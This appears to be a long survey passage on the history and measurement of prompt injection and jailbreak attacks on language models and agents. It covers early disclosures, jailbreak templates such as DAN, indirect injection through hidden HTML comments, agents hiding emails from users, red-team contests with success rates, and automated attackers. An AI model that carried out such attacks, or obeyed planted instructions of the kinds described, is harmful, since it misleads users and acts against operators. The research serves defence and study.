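This is one probability that depends on one sequence. The formula would be the same whether the developer wrote all n tokens or none, so it does not represent the boundary at k. A developer can mark the boundary with a tag or a quotation mark, but the mark is also made of tokens, and an attacker can often type a convincing imitation. Even a mark that customers cannot type only shifts the probabilities. Training can make a model more likely to respect the boundary, but nothing in the model enforces it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still gives this lack of separation as the cause of prompt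 injection.

The customer's instruction can override the developer's because developers want models that follow instructions. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) point out in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* that a model trained only to translate would probably not obey an instruction hidden in its input, because it can only translate. GPT-3 could do many tasks on request, which made it useful but also vulnerable to requests from the wrong person.

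### An earlier private report

Preamble, an AI security company, noticed the problem before Goodside did. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May. It made the report public on 22 September, ten days after Willison's article.

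The next day Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble wrote, in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), that he had discovered the issue first. The dated emails are good evidence that Preamble knew of it in May, though they can't prove that nobody noticed it earlier. The name also predates Willison's article, as a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had asked on 13 May whether a "prompt-injection attack" would work on services built on GPT-3. Willison came up with the term independently and made it popular.

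A private report normally gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Preamble explains in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that this flaw had no quick fix, so it was still there when others found it months later. Because the report was private, developers building products on GPT-3 that summer also got no warning from it.

### From examples to success rates

A single success was enough for Goodside's post to prove that the failure existed, and readers could check it by typing the same text into OpenAI's public test page. But people post the attempts that work, and a screenshot doesn't show how many others failed. Estimating how often an attack works requires choosing the attempts in advance and counting how many succeed.

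On 17 November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* introduced a program that combined handwritten attacks with developers' prompts. The prompts covered 35 kinds of application, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Perez and Ribeiro named two goals of such attacks. "Goal hijacking" makes the model print a phrase of the attacker's choice instead of doing its job, and "prompt leaking" makes it print the developer's instructions. They concluded that even attackers with little skill could exploit GPT-3.

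GPT-3 usually chose each token partly at random, so an attack that failed once could succeed on a later try. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p tries on average. At p = 2%, that is 50 tries, and the chance of at least one success within those 50 is about 64%. A low success rate therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

Sandoval's group reran Perez and Ribeiro's test on more models in 2022 but did not publish the results until 2025. They tested 1,260 variations of the attacks and counted an attack as successful if the model's output was similar enough to the text the attacker wanted.

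| Model | Goal hijacking succeeded | Prompt leaking succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| T5 (Google) | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 24.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 26% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 31% | 0% |
| OPT (Meta) | 45.7% | 2.9% |

Most attempts failed on every model, which nobody could have learned from the posts on Twitter. But the rates apply only to this list of attacks, and a more inventive attacker would probably do better.

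Sandoval and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, and describe Davinci (175 billion parameters) as about four times as vulnerable as Ada (350 million). Their table doesn't support this, since goal hijacking worked slightly more often on Ada. The low figure for GPT-2 fits their other explanation better, which is that the model tended to write something related to the injected instruction without carrying it out.

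They also trained Ada, Babbage and Curie to ignore instructions between two tags, which cut goal hijacking to 0% on all three. But they tested this with the same set of attacks and designed no new ones to get around the tags. Many inventors of image defences had made the same mistake. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that later research found limits to this kind of training.

### Jailbreaks after ChatGPT

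OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and users immediately began looking for ways around the refusals. By 4 December, Willison had published a post titled "A new AI game: Give me ideas for crimes to do". According to *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), public reports of failures appeared within hours whenever a major company released a new language model.

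Many of these jailbreaks used fiction. Users described an imaginary situation in which the chatbot had no restrictions, or claimed to have switched it into a "developer mode". One widely copied template cast it as a character named DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A few enthusiasts collected other users' examples on blogs and in online repositories, and the companies that made the models consulted these too. Researchers later used such collections as data. One group sorted 78 prompts from the website jailbreakchat.com into ten patterns.

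In February 2023 a Stanford student used prompt leaking to get Microsoft's new Bing Chat to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, "Sydney".

Anyone with an account could test a new jailbreak, but perhaps not for long, because companies kept changing their models. Once a jailbreak stopped working, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had repaired the weakness or only blocked a particular wording. An attempt might also have failed by chance.

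### A web page that changes the answer

In most of these cases the attacker typed directly to the chatbot and saw the result on their own screen. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al.) described what could happen when a model reads text from a third party. Willison credits the paper with the term "indirect prompt injection".

The researchers had built imitation assistants with access to tools such as search and email before Microsoft launched Bing Chat. A later revision of the paper adds tests on Bing Chat itself, which could run in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and answer questions about the page the user had open. For these tests, the researchers made pages on their own computer and put instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that a browser doesn't display.

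In one harmless test, a comment in the page's text contained an instruction to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The user saw an ordinary page and asked about Einstein in the sidebar. The software added the page's text, including the comment, to the model's input along with the question. The model continued the whole sequence, and its answer denied that Einstein had won the prize.

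Bing Chat also gave a false summary of an article it cited during this conversation. Without the injected instruction, it summarised the same article correctly. Greshake and colleagues were unsure whether the instruction alone had caused the false summary, because the chatbot's earlier denials were by then part of its input and may also have made a false summary more likely.

The user in this test typed nothing unusual, and the attacker needed no contact with the user or the model. Other tests suggested how much further this could go:

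- An instruction to find out the user's real name led Bing Chat to keep asking about it in later turns.
- An imitation email assistant read a message containing instructions and forwarded it to people in the user's address book.
- Another imitation assistant saved an instruction to talk like a pirate in its long-term memory, and took up the accent again in a new session after reading its notes.

Bing Chat also ended a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar instructions on a web page. Microsoft seemed to be filtering users' messages but not the other text given to the model.

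Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were less reliable. Instructions hidden in a code comment could change its suggestions in small examples, but they worked much less well in larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues left the measurement of success rates to later work, explaining that the result depends on what the user asks and how the conversation develops. They reported that their instructions often worked at the first attempt, and they left spelling mistakes in the instructions to show how little care was needed. To avoid harming anyone, they planted nothing on the public web. Their tests show that a commercial product would follow a stranger's hidden instructions, but not how often this would happen to ordinary users or whether criminals were already trying it. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft.

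### Attackers who needed only English

Wallace's group had needed gradients to find their trigger for GPT-2, but Goodside could ask for what he wanted in ordinary language, because GPT-3 had learned to act on such requests. He did not need a copy of the model, and he could see immediately from the reply whether a wording had worked. Greshake and colleagues note that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. They suggest that security researchers may have neglected such attacks for this reason, although real attackers would have every incentive to use them.

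Between December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each for further names. The sample included researchers and engineers from Microsoft and Google, but also an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. At least two had no education beyond high school. Most were men, and only four of the twelve people the researchers approached who were not men agreed to an interview.

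The researchers recorded nearly 27 hours of video and asked participants to demonstrate an attack where possible. They used grounded theory, which means they built their account of the activity from what participants said and did instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled more than 2,000 passages, grouped them into themes, and identified 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques in five categories.

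| Category | Idea | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Change the form of the request | Asking for the answer as a database table |
| Rhetoric | Persuade the model as one would a person | Asking how to obtain more paper clips, then ever larger amounts |
| Possible worlds | Describe a world with different rules | An "opposite world" where good characters behave badly |
| Fictionalising | Use a familiar genre or role | Getting instructions for raising the dead in the form of a poem |
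| Stratagems | Exploit how the system works | Requesting a new reply until one is suitable |

None of these examples requires programming. Inie's group cite an experiment with 92 participants, which found that people without special training could jailbreak models effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge highly tended to succeed more often.

The interviewees hadn't settled on a name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others spoke of alchemy or spellcasting. Curiosity and fun were the main motives. Some wanted to expose risks before companies built them into products, and others hoped for a job or for attention online. Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

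Inie and colleagues define the activity as non-malicious, but their sample can't show that attackers in general mean no harm. They recruited people who shared their methods openly, and a criminal would have had good reason not to volunteer. The researchers acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Their list of techniques is more useful, because someone with worse intentions can use the same techniques as a hobbyist.

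Most participants kept no organised record of their attempts, so they could seldom have given a success rate. In the resulting confusion, one participant said, some people would request 100 replies to a single prompt, get 12 toxic ones and call the model "12% toxic", although the figure applied only to that prompt.

Academic papers took longer to appear than the posts. Inie told PsyPost that hundreds of papers on attacking language models appeared a year or two after ChatGPT's launch. The journal version of her study, *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), came out two years after the interviews.

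Particular prompts often stopped working within weeks, and the interviewees disagreed about what this meant. One had seen Goodside report that the classic form of prompt injection failed completely against Anthropic's model, and wondered whether the attack's lifespan had been "from early 2022 to late 2022". A professional red teamer could not remember his team ever failing to make a model misbehave, and the repeat test of October 2025 supports his view.

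## Contests and organised red teaming

In a contest, the organiser fixes the targets and the rule for success in advance, many people attack the same targets, and a computer records every attempt, including the failures. The screenshots of 2022 lacked these features. Contestants also test defences that other people built.

### The image contest of 2017

Google Brain, then a Google AI research group, organised an early contest of this kind for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) considered a contest less conclusive than a proof but much closer to real conditions than inventors' tests of their own methods.

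Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. Each attack received a photograph and a limit on how much it could change each pixel value. The organisers drew this limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. The attack had to return an altered photograph without querying the classifiers it would be tested against. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished photographs, then ran the defences on the altered versions. A defence's score was the share of altered photographs it labelled correctly, averaged over all the attacks.

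The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a chosen one. A team led from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Its attack added momentum to the repeated gradient step:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁).

Here g is a running total of the gradients, and μ sets how quickly older ones lose weight. An attack that follows only the latest gradient tends to exploit quirks of the network it was computed on. The running total smooths these out, so the altered picture is more likely to fool a network the attacker has never seen. The team also computed the gradient on eight networks at once, and its attack fooled the defences 78% of the time on average.

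| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua team | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Runner-up | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The last column is a better guide to security than the average, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best. The average depends on who entered, and every weak attack raises it. If the organisers had ranked defences by their worst result, the defence that placed 24th would have won.

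The baseline probably did so badly because its developers published it after the first round. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that this let others attack it with full access. Attackers had no such access to most of the entries, so even 53.6% is only an upper bound. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) describes the next year's contest, in which attack programs could query each model a limited number of times to look for the smallest change that fooled it.

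### Red teaming in the laboratories, 2022

In 2022, two AI companies studied attacks on their own language models, one using a model to generate the attacks and the other paying people to write them.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind (a different Perez from the one who wrote *Ignore Previous Prompt*) published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions, or more than 18,000, drew one. They then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The share that did so rose above 40%, but most of the questions were now variations on one question, what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

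Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack models of three sizes, and collected 38,961 attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that models trained on human preferences were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other kinds of model showed no clear trend with size. Around 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the results depended heavily on a small group.

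### Public contests on language models

Public contests drew many more people. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, visitors took turns trying to make anonymised chatbots break set rules. In HackAPrompt, which Sander Schulhoff and colleagues ran online that year, players had to make a model print an exact phrase or reveal a secret, despite developer instructions that grew stricter at each level. Tensor Trust, by Sam Toyer and colleagues, is an online game in which players write instructions to guard their own accounts and try to get into other players' accounts.

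SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, hosted a contest in 2024 in which teams hid a secret in a model's instructions and then tried to extract other teams' secrets. LLMail-Inject was a contest for the conference's 2025 meeting. Players sent messages to a simulated email assistant and tried to make it send an email its user had not requested.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, moved on to agents with a wider range of tools. In its spring 2025 contest, participants tried to make agents violate their own policies, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. A second contest, in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent both take the harmful action and hide it from the user, a stricter rule than in the first contest (Dziemian, Lin and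 colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks ordinary to the user.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Target | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
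| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | Over 17,000 conversations | Eight chatbots | Breaking a rule set by the challenge | About 15% of conversations |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | About 2,800 | About 600,000 prompts | Three models | Printing a set phrase or secret | 7.7% in practice, 83.2% of submissions |
| Tensor Trust, from 2023 | Open to anyone online | Over 563,000 attacks | Other players' defences | Printing the words that grant access | Depends on the opponent's defence |
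| SaTML, 2024 | 163 teams | Over 137,000 conversations | Other teams' defences | Extracting the secret | Every defence broken at least once |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 | 208,095 distinct attacks | Email assistant with several defences | Sending an unauthorised email | Varied by level and defence |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 22 models in 44 scenarios | Violating the agent's policy | 12.7% of user sessions |
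| Gray Swan, late 2025 (reported 2026) | 464 | 271,588 | 13 models in 41 scenarios | Harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | 3.2% of attempts |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the contests. In the spring 2025 contest, indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Later that year, indirect injection succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, but that contest used different models and scenarios, and the attack usually had to stay hidden.

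### How the denominator changes the result

The late 2025 contest recorded 271,588 attempts. Players could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they made 67,634 submissions. The judges accepted 8,648, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The gap between these two rates was much wider in HackAPrompt, where people mostly submitted prompts that had already worked when they tried them.

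A third measure is the number of scenarios in which a model failed at least once. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in the late 2025 contest, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 successes. Yet players made it misbehave at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, succeeded 8.5% of the time, and it failed at least once in all 37 scenarios.

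The two figures for Opus 4.5 fit together easily. Spread evenly, 12,000 attempts would give each scenario about 324. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would be

1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 0.80,

and about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have been broken. The actual number was 13, so the successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios than chance would suggest, either because those were easier or because players spent more time on them.

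In the spring contest, players made every model violate its policy in every type of behaviour they targeted, although only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). The rate per attempt indicates how much work an attacker faces. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its payments also needs the rate per target, because a single success may cause a loss.

Attackers can reuse successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One player's template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who copies such a template needs far fewer attempts than the person who found it.

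### People against automated attackers

For several years, skilled people seemed better than software at attacking language models. Nathaniel Li and colleagues gave the best-known evidence in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). People succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests against defences against which automated attacks had reported success rates in the single digits. Some of this advantage came from longer conversations, since people could send the model several messages and most of the automated attacks could send only one.

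OpenAI wrote in an account of its own red-teaming research that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Ethan Perez's group had run into the same problem.

The repeat test by Nasr and colleagues in October 2025 compared their contest players with an automated search more directly, using 29 scenarios that both had attacked. In the search, a language model generated attacks and revised the most promising ones based on the target's responses, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

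| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All players together | 100% |
| Best player who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

Hundreds of people could attempt these scenarios, while the search ran only once on each, and its results varied considerably between runs. The 100% figure is therefore a poor measure of what one skilled person can do. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them. The best player led by six percentage points, or about two scenarios.

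*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts on a set of public challenges and found that automated attempts succeeded more often on most of them. People sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning. However, players chose their own methods, and those who could automate an attack may have been more skilled to begin with.

The strongest evidence for automation so far comes from OpenAI, which trained a model to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training it together with a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid attack that succeeded, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while completing their original task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and the attacker had to find new ones. Using several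 defenders discouraged it from settling on a single trick, as the 2022 attacker had done.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios in a copy of the late 2025 contest, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the target first.

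Wallace and colleagues describe the measure behind the 13% as an average attack success rate. It can't be the players' combined result, because Opus 4.5 had the smallest share of its scenarios broken in the original contest, at 35%, so the players together must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that share. The comparison is between GPT-Red's final attack, chosen after many queries, and something like a typical human attack. Using the players' combined result would narrow the gap but might not close it.

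GPT-Red had other advantages. It had trained against closely related OpenAI models, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. Few real attackers could afford that much computing power. OpenAI also ran the test itself, on its own models.

GPT-Red did succeed outside the contest. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its assigned goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

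It is no longer generally true that skilled people beat automated attackers. On a fixed scenario with a clear goal and plenty of queries, the best automated attackers now probably do better than most people. It is less clear that these attackers are more inventive. Wallace and colleagues present one style of attack as GPT-Red's own discovery, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had listed a very similar one among players' common strategies a year earlier. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. People had designed all the scenarios in the contest that GPT-Red won.

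### Limits of contest evidence

Contest players are self-selected. Bozdemir and Bertollo report in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* that 504 people registered for a ten-day contest run by two security companies, and 217 took part. Like the people Inie's group interviewed, contest players don't necessarily resemble criminals, who may have more time and a particular victim in mind. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled players had a disproportionate influence on their results, as in Ganguli's study.

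Prizes influence what players do. The spring 2025 contest had a $171,800 prize pool and rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first. This encourages players to reuse a working attack on as many targets as possible. In the contest run by Nasr's group, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200. These rules encourage players to shorten their attacks, which a thief has no reason to do.

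Players may also not know what they are attacking. Nasr and colleagues did not tell their players that some models had defences, so the players could not plan around these as a well-informed attacker would. In one odd result, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, but 23.8% succeeded on the same task with a filter called PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who played and what they had already learned.

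The late 2025 contest gave attackers more help than they would usually have. They saw the whole conversation before writing the attack, and the organisers asked companies to switch off the filters they normally use with their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-step attacks. They did not test attacks that build up over several steps, and they judged each submission only once, although the same attack on the same model often failed when repeated.

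Coverage is also uneven across languages. In a 2026 challenge in Singapore, the government agency IMDA (2026) compared attempts to extract a secret in English and Khmer. Extraction took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, while a single simple question worked immediately in Khmer. This is only one comparison, but a model that does well in an English-language contest may be much weaker in a language with less training data.

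The models tested in these contests soon go out of date. Organisers added GPT-5.1 to the late 2025 contest partway through, and by July 2026 OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 with attacks from GPT-Red. Gray Swan plans to repeat its contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Companies also pay outsiders to attack a single product's safeguards, but those programmes don't compare many models.

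## Counts of papers, venues and research groups

Nobody keeps an official register of papers on adversarial machine learning, so estimates of how far research has moved from classifiers to generative models must be based on lists kept by individuals, universities and companies. Each list has its own criteria for inclusion.

### Carlini's list and its continuation

By November 2019, Carlini was pointing newcomers to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the original list stopped growing in September 2025 with 13,697 entries. A research group at the Japanese university has continued the list, adding 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

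A program makes the selection. It scans new papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, often before peer review, and it resembles an early spam filter. It uses a method called TF-IDF, which in its standard form gives each word i in a paper the value

xᵢ = (number of times the word occurs) × log(N/nᵢ),

where N is the number of papers in the collection and nᵢ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every paper, such as "the", gets a value of zero because log 1 = 0. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these values into a probability:

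p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ wᵢxᵢ)).

The Waseda group used Carlini's list to train the weights wᵢ and the constant b. The program adds every paper for which p is at least 40%.

On papers held back from training, the program reached an AUC of 0.998, meaning it scored a random paper from Carlini's list higher than a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. The new list can still contain many unrelated papers, because most papers on arXiv are about something else. If the program scanned 100,000 papers and wrongly accepted 0.3% of the 97,500 that didn't belong, it would add about 290 unrelated papers. A few titles from August 2026 look out of place, including one on detecting SQL injection and one on recognising machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

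Carlini's list grew by an average of about 2,200 papers a year between November 2019 and September 2025, and its continuation is growing by about 2,900 a year. These figures give no sign of a collapse, but they don't prove that research is speeding up, because the selection method has changed and the earlier average doesn't show how fast Carlini's list was growing by 2025.

Judging by their titles, a good part of the 226 papers from August 2026 is plainly the older kind of research, so the growth does not seem to consist entirely of jailbreak papers. The 20 highest-scoring titles concern traffic signs, malware detectors, network intrusion, financial fraud and other familiar targets, and none mentions a jailbreak or prompt injection. The first title to mention jailbreaks has a score of 89%, and many more follow below it. The program favours papers that resemble Carlini's older entries, so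 the ranking exaggerates the prominence of classifier research.

### Papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection

The most useful yearly figures for language models come from *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers from Promptfoo's database of LLM vulnerabilities. They used a language model to extract every named attack that works through a finished model's inputs, which excludes poisoning. They found at least one such attack in 863 of the papers.

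| Period | Papers | Share of attack mentions that introduced a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 | 52.4% |
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 26.9% |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 19.1% |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 14.7% |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 16.8% |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 17.9% |
| 1 January–10 April 2026 | 259 | 20.4% |

The yearly total in Promptfoo's set rose from 45 papers in 2023 to 365 in 2025, and the first hundred days of 2026 added 259. Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria for including a paper, so the flat year in 2025 and the jump in early 2026 might partly reflect how the company collects papers. The set starts in 2023, so it misses Perez and Ribeiro's paper of November 2022.

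Far more papers in this literature cover jailbreaks than prompt injection. Iyer and colleagues found jailbreaks in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192, with some papers covering both. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), which drew on four public reading lists, found a proportionally wider gap, with 246 papers on jailbreaks and 33 on prompt injection. An especially prominent attack, the suffix search that Zou's group published in 2023, appears under 29 different names in 376 of the papers Iyer and colleagues collected.

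Between the second half of 2023 and early 2026, attacks that make a model write forbidden text fell from 92% to 74% of the distinct attacks in the collection. Attacks that make a system take an unauthorised action, such as calling a tool or changing a file, rose from 5% to 16%. This shift is consistent with the spread of agents, which have tools that attackers can misuse.

Comparing the two series would almost certainly understate how much of the field concerns language models. The Promptfoo papers averaged about 47 a month from July 2025 to 10 April 2026, while the Waseda list has grown by about 240 a month. But Iyer and colleagues refer to an LLM security literature of at least 10,000 papers, so their 863 papers are a small selection from it. The two lists also overlap, since the Waseda program accepts some jailbreak papers.

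Other collections are smaller because they apply stricter rules. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) had gathered 272 papers on attacks and defences by May 2026. In *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Singh and Gupta (2026) searched only two databases of published research and found 410 papers on LLM security for 2021 to 2025. None dates from 2021, and most of the growth came after 2023. The totals can't be compared, but every collection that gives dates shows a steep rise from 2023.

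### Countries and organisations

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts articles on adversarial machine learning by the country where their authors work. The last column below shows the share of each country's articles that are highly cited, which ETO defines as being in the top 10% by citations for their year of publication.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Citations per article | Share of articles that are highly cited |
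|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 25.9 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 11.7 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 35.0 | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 39.8 | 20% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 30.6 | 15% |
| Singapore | 641 | 119% | 44.9 | 22% |

The six-year totals understate how much the ranking changed. If each country's output had changed by its own constant amount each year, China would have gone from about 980 articles in 2019 to 2,010 in 2024, the United States from 1,060 to 960, and India from 215 to 1,070. The United States would have fallen from first to third. These are rough estimates, since actual output surely changed less evenly.

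Citation averages probably overstate the gap between the United States and China, because older articles have had longer to collect citations and a larger share of American articles are old. ETO identifies highly cited articles separately for each year, which removes most of this advantage. By that measure, the shares of highly cited articles are close, at 14% for the United States and 12% for China, and China has more of them in total (1,084 to 854).

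ETO defines the topic broadly. China's 8,984 articles are 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 articles in six years. Carlini's list has fewer than half as many over a longer period. ETO's *Documentation* explains that an article usually counts towards a subject if that subject is among its three best matches, and calls this a liberal standard. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, lists the topics for which CSET trained a dedicated classifier. These include AI safety, cybersecurity and LLM development but not adversarial machine learning, so ETO probably relies on its general subject scores for this topic.

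ETO does not explain whether a paper on jailbreaks counts as adversarial machine learning, so the American decline is hard to interpret. American researchers may have published less, or they may have moved to questions that ETO files under language models or AI safety. Companies may also have stopped publishing some of their work, and ETO warns that it can't see unpublished research. It also warns that it has few articles in Chinese, so China's lead is probably larger than the table suggests.

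Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Chinese Academy of Sciences comes first with 545 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 384. Among companies, Microsoft leads with 140 articles, Tencent has 128 and Alibaba 125. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten companies, although the tenth, Nvidia, has only 32 articles. Article counts are therefore a poor guide to who influences attacks on commercial language models.

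### Venues and what they reward

Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, where reviewers accept or reject full papers. Four conferences lead in computer security: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), USENIX Security, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) counted 6,748 papers at these four up to 2023, about half of the papers at the 11 security venues it covers.

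Those 11 venues do not include the two that specialise in machine learning, AISec and SaTML. AISec is a workshop on AI and security that meets alongside CCS. SaTML is a full conference that began in 2023 and has hosted some of the contests. It accepts papers that correct earlier research, such as the review in which Meeus's group found flaws in tests of membership inference. It also still accepts work on the older subject of evading classifiers. One such paper, on Carlini's list of publications, was runner-up for a SaTML distinguished paper award in 2024.

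NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading general machine learning conferences, while CVPR, ICCV and ECCV specialise in computer vision. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) compared what these venues publish, using the papers cited in 16 systematic reviews of AI security and privacy. Zhang classified a paper as an attack if its main contribution was to find, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defence if it was mainly about preventing, detecting or withstanding attacks.

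| Venue | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| CVPR | 4.64 |
| ICCV | 10.00 |
| ECCV | 17.00 |

The difference between security conferences and general machine-learning conferences fits what their reviewers look for. Security reviewers want a believable attacker and a system worth attacking, and one convincing break can be enough for a paper. Machine-learning reviewers are used to papers that propose a method and report a better score on a shared benchmark, and a new defence fits that pattern. This may also explain why most of the defences that Athalye's and Tramèr's groups broke came from machine-learning conferences.

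The vision figures are less reliable. One of the 16 reviews covers black-box attacks and cites 172 attack papers but only five defences. Many of those attacks are probably on image classifiers, so this one review may account for much of the imbalance at CVPR, ICCV and ECCV.

For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues searched the 2023 and 2024 programmes of the four security conferences and four software-engineering ones. They found more than 1,000 papers with a relevant keyword, such as "learning" or "GPT", in the title or abstract. Only 72 of these dealt with security and depended on a language model. That is at most about 7% of the full programmes, which also included papers without a keyword. Slightly more than half of the 72 concerned the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for other security tasks, such as finding bugs in code.

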